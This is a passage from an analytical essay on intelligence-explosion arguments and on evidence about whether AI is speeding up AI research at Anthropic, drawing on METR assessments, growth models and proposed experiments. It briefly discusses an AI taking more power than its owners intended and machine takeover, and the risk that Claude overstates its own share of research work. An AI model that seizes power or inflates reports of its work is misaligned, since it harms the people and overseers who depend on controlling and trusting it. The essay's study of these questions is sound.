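|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite since year 10 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | Infinite since year 10 |

When k is below 1, percentage growth slows as intelligence rises. When k is exactly 1, percentage growth stays constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. When k is above 1, percentage growth speeds up, and intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date. With k at 2, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, and all the doublings together take ten years.

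People usually argue for an intelligence explosion by saying that smarter systems will improve themselves faster. That is true in all three columns. When k is ½ and I has reached 4, the system is gaining 0.2 units a year, twice as much as at the start. But its growth has fallen from 10% a year to 5%, and nobody would call that an explosion. Anyone who concludes from faster improvement alone that there will be an explosion has assumed a value of k.

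Thorstad argues that even exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most forecasters of an explosion therefore expect something like the column for k = 2, at least for a while. He points out that such growth rarely lasts. World population grew this way for part of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

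Several of his objections give reasons to expect k to be low. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

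But the eighteenfold figure can also support the other side. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over that period, it grew about three-million-fold. An industry staffed entirely by AI researchers running on its own chips might have increased its research effort far more than eighteenfold, which would have more than offset the growing difficulty. As Thorstad acknowledges, many models that predict an explosion already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. An explosion depends on research effort rising faster than that difficulty.

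His point about bottlenecks is a better reply to the example of the imaginary industry. If AI made nine-tenths of the work of improving chips instantaneous and the other tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Factories and experiments take time, however many researchers there are. Anyone who claims that k is above 1 has to explain which steps would still be slow, though this doesn't show that k is below 1 in every kind of AI research.

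### A scale that doesn't depend on the claim

So far, we have treated I as a number that anybody could read off a dial. Suppose that a second researcher measures intelligence by J, the natural logarithm of I. When k is 1:

$$J=\ln I \qquad \frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{1}{I}\,\frac{dI}{dt}=c$$

J grows by the same amount every year, so one researcher reports exponential growth and the other reports a straight line, though they are watching the same machine do the same things. When k is 2, taking the logarithm doesn't remove the explosion, because J also becomes infinite in year 10. But a third researcher could get a straight line in that case by using 1 − 1/I, which equals 0.1t. The same improvement can look steady or explosive, depending on the scale.

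In chess, the same improvement can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 Elo points a year. Its rating rises linearly, but the expected ratio of its score to the opponent's grows exponentially, reaching 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight.

Thorstad's final objection has this problem. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, and gives chess and Go ratings as examples. He asks defenders of the explosion to supply a measure that has grown exponentially. The ratio of scores in the same games is such a measure. Because it's so easy to find, the linear growth in Elo points is little evidence against an explosion, though finding it doesn't support an explosion either.

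Thorstad's point is stronger when he applies it to transistors. The number on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware would have to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that whoever says this must explain what the number measures and why a machine with more of what it measures would be a better designer, though he doesn't claim that the statement is meaningless.

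Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposed using only measures that fit our intuitions well enough, but intuition is little help with distances this large. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 1,000. AI++ needs a score of 1,999 if it has to be as many points above the human as the human is above the mouse, but a million if it has to exceed the human by the same ratio.

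Claims about events and dates are safer, because the choice of scale for I can't change the date on which somebody cures a disease or builds a fusion power station. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that can accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Someone still has to decide which advances make up a century of progress, but they can list them before the AI arrives. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback into three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. People can measure each loop separately, and one might run away while another stalls.

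### Did intelligence put humans in charge?

People who doubt these growth models often hear a simpler argument, that humans rule the earth because they are the most intelligent animal, not because they are strong or fast, so a more intelligent machine would rule humans. This resembles the inference from the general's victories to his next campaign, and it is weak in the same way, because something else may have produced the success.

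The main rival cause is culture, meaning the knowledge and tools that people inherit from earlier generations. Lipton's contrasts help to separate culture from intelligence. Part of the reason humans rather than chimpanzees run the world is that human brains can do things that chimpanzee brains can't. But brains are a poor explanation of why humans have nuclear reactors now and had none 20,000 years ago, because brains have changed little since then, while knowledge has accumulated.

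The same comparison can be made between people alive at the same time. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in central Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people found enough to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. We can explain these outcomes without supposing that King or the Yandruwandha were more intelligent than Burke and Wills.

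Intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering, so a mind has to be of a certain kind before it can benefit from culture. Intelligence and culture both seem necessary for human dominance, but we can't infer from that dominance how much more power a given increase in intelligence would bring.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Farming, science and computers all came from people who could not use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He reasoned that if culture achieved so much while brains stayed the same, a machine that could also improve its own brain should progress much faster. That is a good reason to expect some acceleration. But it also implies that much of what we credit to human intelligence came from culture, which accumulates over generations and among millions of people.

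Hanson played down Chalmers's conclusion by pointing out that IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and that culture was developing too, so the world might reach AI++ levels of intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries. He granted that culture was more powerful, but thought it had taken something like 100,000 years to raise the intelligence of human communities by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human.

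A language model starts with what it has learned from a large part of what people have written down, and thousands of copies could share what they find out. If culture is the most important cause, the key measure is how quickly AI systems add to that knowledge, which depends on experiments and equipment as well as on how clever any one system is.

### Strange intelligence and power

The argument from human dominance also assumes that mice, humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny this. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some fields with surprising failures in others, in patterns unlike those of any human. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but hold that any way of combining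 all those goals and environments into one number is arbitrary.

In the lamp game, changing the weights of the two environments reversed the ranking of two agents, and it could do the same for a person and an AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without a single ranking, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the case for an explosion requires intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. People can sensibly say that a weightlifter is stronger than a child, though strength is also made up of many abilities that don't always go together. That seems right for large differences, as Yvain said about dogs and generals. Good defined his machine as one that beats people at everything, so it would be ahead however we weighted the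 different abilities. But a concept that is precise enough to call one thing much more intelligent than another may still be too fuzzy for an equation with a value of k in it.

Strange intelligence is a problem for Good's wording more than for Chalmers's. An AI that was superb at AI research but bad at negotiating would not meet Good's definition. It could still start a feedback loop under Chalmers's argument, which requires only some ability that amplifies itself. That loop would not necessarily improve other abilities, such as negotiating. Chalmers said he had no knockdown argument that it would, but he suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting.

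Political or military power is further still from skill at AI research. Philosophical Disquisitions lists the connection between intelligence and power as a separate issue. It is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They attribute the growth of human power more to technology than to biology, and think people can let AI systems become more capable without giving them more power.

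If someone defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, then a superintelligent machine whose goal is to run the world will very probably succeed, because a machine that usually failed to achieve its goals would not count as superintelligent. This conclusion is as safe as Good's third step, for the same reason. But the evidence that a particular machine is superintelligent would presumably come from its research or its test scores, which measure something else. To predict from these that it will take control, one would also need evidence that it could get money, allies and equipment, and that the people who now have them could not stop it.

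Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction doesn't guarantee safety. People give power to systems they find useful, and a capable AI with access to bank accounts and computer networks might take more power than its owners intended. Yudkowsky thought the definition of intelligence hardly mattered once a machine could build a shell of machinery around a star, since it would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent. He was right about such a machine, but we still need a reason to expect that the machine that writes the best software will become able to build that shell.

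## Does faster AI progress show that AI is speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the feedback loop Good predicted was starting to happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

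Amodei can see data inside his company that outsiders can't. People who repeat his claim usually have only the pace of progress to go on. Like the general's admirers, they can easily reason in a circle, explaining fast progress by AI's skill at building AI and then citing that progress as evidence of the skill. Fast progress can still support the claim, but only to the extent that progress would have been slower without AI's help.

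Many things other than AI's contribution to research could have made AI progress fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the inputs to AI research have grown. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Staff numbers at the leading companies have doubled or tripled each year. The companies also pay for training data, but there are hardly any public figures on how much they spend.

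These increases explain why progress is fast, but not necessarily why it is getting *faster*. If a company has tripled its chips every year for a decade, we should expect quick and fairly steady progress. A cause can explain a change of pace only if it has changed too, as it would if the company began to quintuple its chips each year. So pointing out that companies are buying a lot of chips isn't enough to answer Amodei, and a list of impressive new models doesn't support him unless it shows that progress is faster than before.

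### The factor left over

Economists have long faced a similar problem. In the 1950s Robert Solow worked out how much of America's economic growth came from extra workers and machines, and attributed the remainder to technical change, very broadly defined. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this kind of remainder a measure of our ignorance.

AI researchers do the same sum with "effective compute", the amount of computing power that older methods would need to match a new model. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold in a year while physical compute, the computing that developers actually use, grows fivefold:

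$$15 = 5 \times 3$$

Researchers call the remaining factor of 3 "algorithmic progress", on the assumption that better methods made each chip three times as useful. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate it this way because they can't observe it directly.

In the claim that effective compute grew 15-fold because physical compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold, the 3 is just 15 divided by 5. Nobody has measured the algorithms, so citing the 3 as a cause of the 15 adds nothing. If physical compute had actually grown 7.5-fold, the estimate of algorithmic progress would drop to 2, although the algorithms would be just as good. The estimate also includes anything else that nobody counted, such as better training data.

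To learn more, researchers have to measure the methods separately. They can train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, on the same chips, and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues mention one such measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure doesn't depend on guesses about how much computing the newest models used, so it can serve as a check on the remainder. The check is limited because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and some methods help large models much more than small ones.

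That difference can make the remainder grow even when nobody has discovered anything. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose a model's capability, C, is its training compute, T, multiplied by the quality of the known algorithms, A. Algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them, so A counts only up to the value of T. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 10 × 10, or 100. The next year the developers triple their compute to 30 and discover no new algorithms. The added compute lets them make fuller use of the algorithms they already had, and C rises to 30 × 30, or 900. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets 10 in the first year and 30 in the second, and wrongly concludes that algorithms have become three times better.

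### Estimates from 1.5 to 10

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that they would support almost any explanation of what drives AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several, each giving the factor by which the computing needed for a given result shrinks each year. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text.

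| What the estimate covers | Gain in one year | Gain if it continues for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 3× |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 16× |
| Pretraining, from another study | 3× | 27× |
| All stages of development | 3.5× | 43× |
| All stages, from another study | 10× | 1,000× |

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. An estimate for pretraining leaves out later stages, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The first two rows come from one study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that progress had been faster at large scale. If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

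The last two rows are harder to reconcile because both are meant to cover everything. Companies have published little about how much computing they have used for training since 2024, so analysts have to guess the number to divide by. It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. If he is right, much of the credit in this table belongs to whoever collects and cleans the data.

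Even a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress would not show how much of it came from AI, because people also improve algorithms, using chips to run their experiments. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew about threefold a year. Growth in effort would then be enough to explain the progress without any help from AI. To credit AI with a speed-up, we would have to subtract the effects of extra staff, experiments and data from algorithmic progress, which is itself what remains after other factors are subtracted.

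### A quarter of the work

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's contribution directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by Claude, its own AI model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

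Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other records of the work. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the index will be too high, and it may rise whenever a new model describes its work more confidently. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work that AI produced. People could check for this bias by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

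But accurate ratings would still measure a share of the work, and a share isn't a speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, called the figure "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The 26% is compatible with a speed-up, no change or a slowdown. Suppose it means that Claude leads tasks that would have taken people 26% of their time, and that the other 74% takes as long as before:

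| Time for the tasks Claude leads, including checking | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| Twice as long as people would have taken | 0.79× |
| The same | 1.00× |
| Half as long | 1.15× |
| No time at all | 1.35× |

The share might also have grown because Claude took on extra work. If researchers do the 74 tasks they would have done anyway, and Claude does 26 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but has saved no time. But the table may understate the benefit because it leaves out the tasks on which Claude collaborates. Those make up roughly two-thirds of the work and could account for most of the gain.

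### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers forecast that AI would cut task times by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

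The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so its 19% figure is a poor guide to what AI does today. The gap between people's perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution, because people may not have become better at judging their own speed as the tools improved.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. The trial was therefore likely to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that its data could not show by how much.

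Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026. By October, staff with access to Anthropic's best unreleased model put their gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's gain is not the whole company's.

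Even if a worker reports their own gain correctly, the company's gain can be much smaller, because research also needs chips for experiments and a faster programmer may just wait longer to use them. Cunningham and colleagues use the rule that a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If we apply this rule to large changes too, a 12-fold increase in what people get done multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. If staff exaggerate and the real increase is 4-fold, research effort is multiplied by about 1.6.

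Studies of ordinary software show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those rates, programmers produce more than twice as much activity for each release as before. A study by He and colleagues also found that the output of code had risen far more than releases. Programmers may be writing longer code for the same job, or their code may be waiting for review. The companies building AI might use the extra code better, but these studies are a reason not to infer much from Anthropic's statement that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day by mid-2026 as in 2024.

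In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for results instead of activity. On his reading, performance on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had stayed flat. Flat scores are some evidence that AI isn't driving research forward, but they count most heavily against the idea that AI is already doing research on its own, because a tool can speed people up without doing their jobs for them, as search engines did. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) took a different view of the trend in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that these research abilities were becoming harder to measure.

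### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Only AI-attributable acceleration counts, meaning the part of a speed-up that would not have happened without AI doing the work, so a doubling caused by a huge purchase of chips would not meet the threshold.

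The company assesses the threshold in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. The second figure compares how fast scores on a benchmark index have risen recently with how fast they rose before. That comparison can show that progress has sped up, but we need other evidence to find out why.

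The best evidence so far comes from METR, a group outside the company. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on models, computing and staff, and let it interview about fifteen people. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

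METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR based this on more than the pace of progress. It was confident in ruling out an important alternative explanation, a faster increase in training compute. It also had data on Anthropic's algorithms and on which staff had contributed to progress, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling due to AI. It thought other causes had played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

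The faster progress could still have other explanations. METR's finding about computing covers training, but companies also use chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have sped up less, and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the index gained 10 points a year in a slow period and then 19, the increase is 1.9-fold, but it is only about 1.6-fold if the normal rate was 12.

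METR may have dealt with some of these worries in passages the public can't read. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

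Outsiders therefore have to judge how far to trust METR. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion is more persuasive than if it had made up its mind before seeing the records. It now seems more likely than not that AI has sped up Anthropic's research considerably, because METR had access to those records. The fact that Claude was improving twice as fast would be much weaker evidence on its own.

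It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that it apparently had. If AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures fall slightly short. In those figures, the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would raise it to 1.8.

Even that sum depends on dividing credit among causes, which can't be done neatly when the causes multiply each other. Suppose AI raises the pace 1.4-fold and extra chips for experiments also raise it 1.4-fold. Together they raise it from 1 to 1.96. Without AI the pace would have been 1.4, so AI accounts for 0.56 of the 0.96 increase, or 58%. By the same reasoning, so do the chips. Each figure correctly measures how much of the increase would be lost without that cause, but the two add up to 117%. A company that reports an AI-attributable share should say which counterfactual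 it used.

### Help that runs out

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each gain to lead to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number above 1, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, so the current pace is a poor guide to the number.

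Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is that strong. They multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per unit of capability} \times \text{capability gain from better algorithms} > 1$$

They took the first quantity to be 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year. The third was about 6.5 if we measure capability in points on Epoch's index, which means that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, so a model that is one point better has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

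They had almost no direct evidence for the real figure, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, an extra point of capability eventually yields about 0.6 of a point through better research, which yields about 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 1.5 points on top of the original.

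Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. They also thought the return per point was probably rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate today's return. The staff's newer figure of 12 would raise the estimate, but it is also self-reported. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which is a stronger sign that companies value AI's help. A company that diverts chips to AI coding presumably expects a benefit, but the size of the share is unclear, since it could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

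If the 9% is roughly right, Amodei could be right that AI is the main reason for faster progress without an intelligence explosion being under way. The loop might also work only for what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, where a computer can check the answer.

### An experiment that would settle it

An AI developer could measure how much AI speeds up research by varying only the AI that its researchers use. Suppose it has forty research teams. It gives twenty, chosen at random, its newest model and gives the other twenty the best model from a year earlier. Every team has the same number of people, the same chips for experiments and the same data. After six months, the developer uses each team's methods to train a model of a standard size and records how much computing the training takes to reach a fixed score on tests that no team has seen.

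This would measure finished research and count the time people spend checking what AI produces, so the result wouldn't depend on lines of code or on how fast people feel they are working. An old model is a better comparison than no AI, because researchers might refuse to work without AI, as METR's programmers did. Comparing against an old model would also measure what the extra capability adds, the number missing from the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

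If newer models caused the pace to double, teams with the old model should make about half as much progress. If chips, staff and data caused it, the two groups should make about equal progress, since they have the same amounts of all three. Forty teams would be enough to distinguish these explanations. If a typical team's progress differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, the experiment would estimate the effect of AI to within a factor of about 1.4 either way, but it could easily miss a gain of 15%. The company would also have to stop the teams from sharing discoveries, or the newest model would help both groups.

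Few companies competing to build better AI would give half their researchers an old model for an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If governments adopted them, companies might have more reason to run the experiment, because regulators would need to know how much of the research AI was driving. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier substitute, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would help to show whether chips limit research more than people do, but METR's programmers misjudged AI's effect even on their own tasks, and managers would be guessing about a hypothetical company.

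A company could learn more from an interruption. If a security problem forces it to withdraw its newest model from its own staff for a month, it can compare that month's research with the months before and after. One interruption is weak evidence, since the staff may spend the month on work they had put off. Several interruptions, at times the researchers didn't choose, would begin to resemble the experiment with forty teams.
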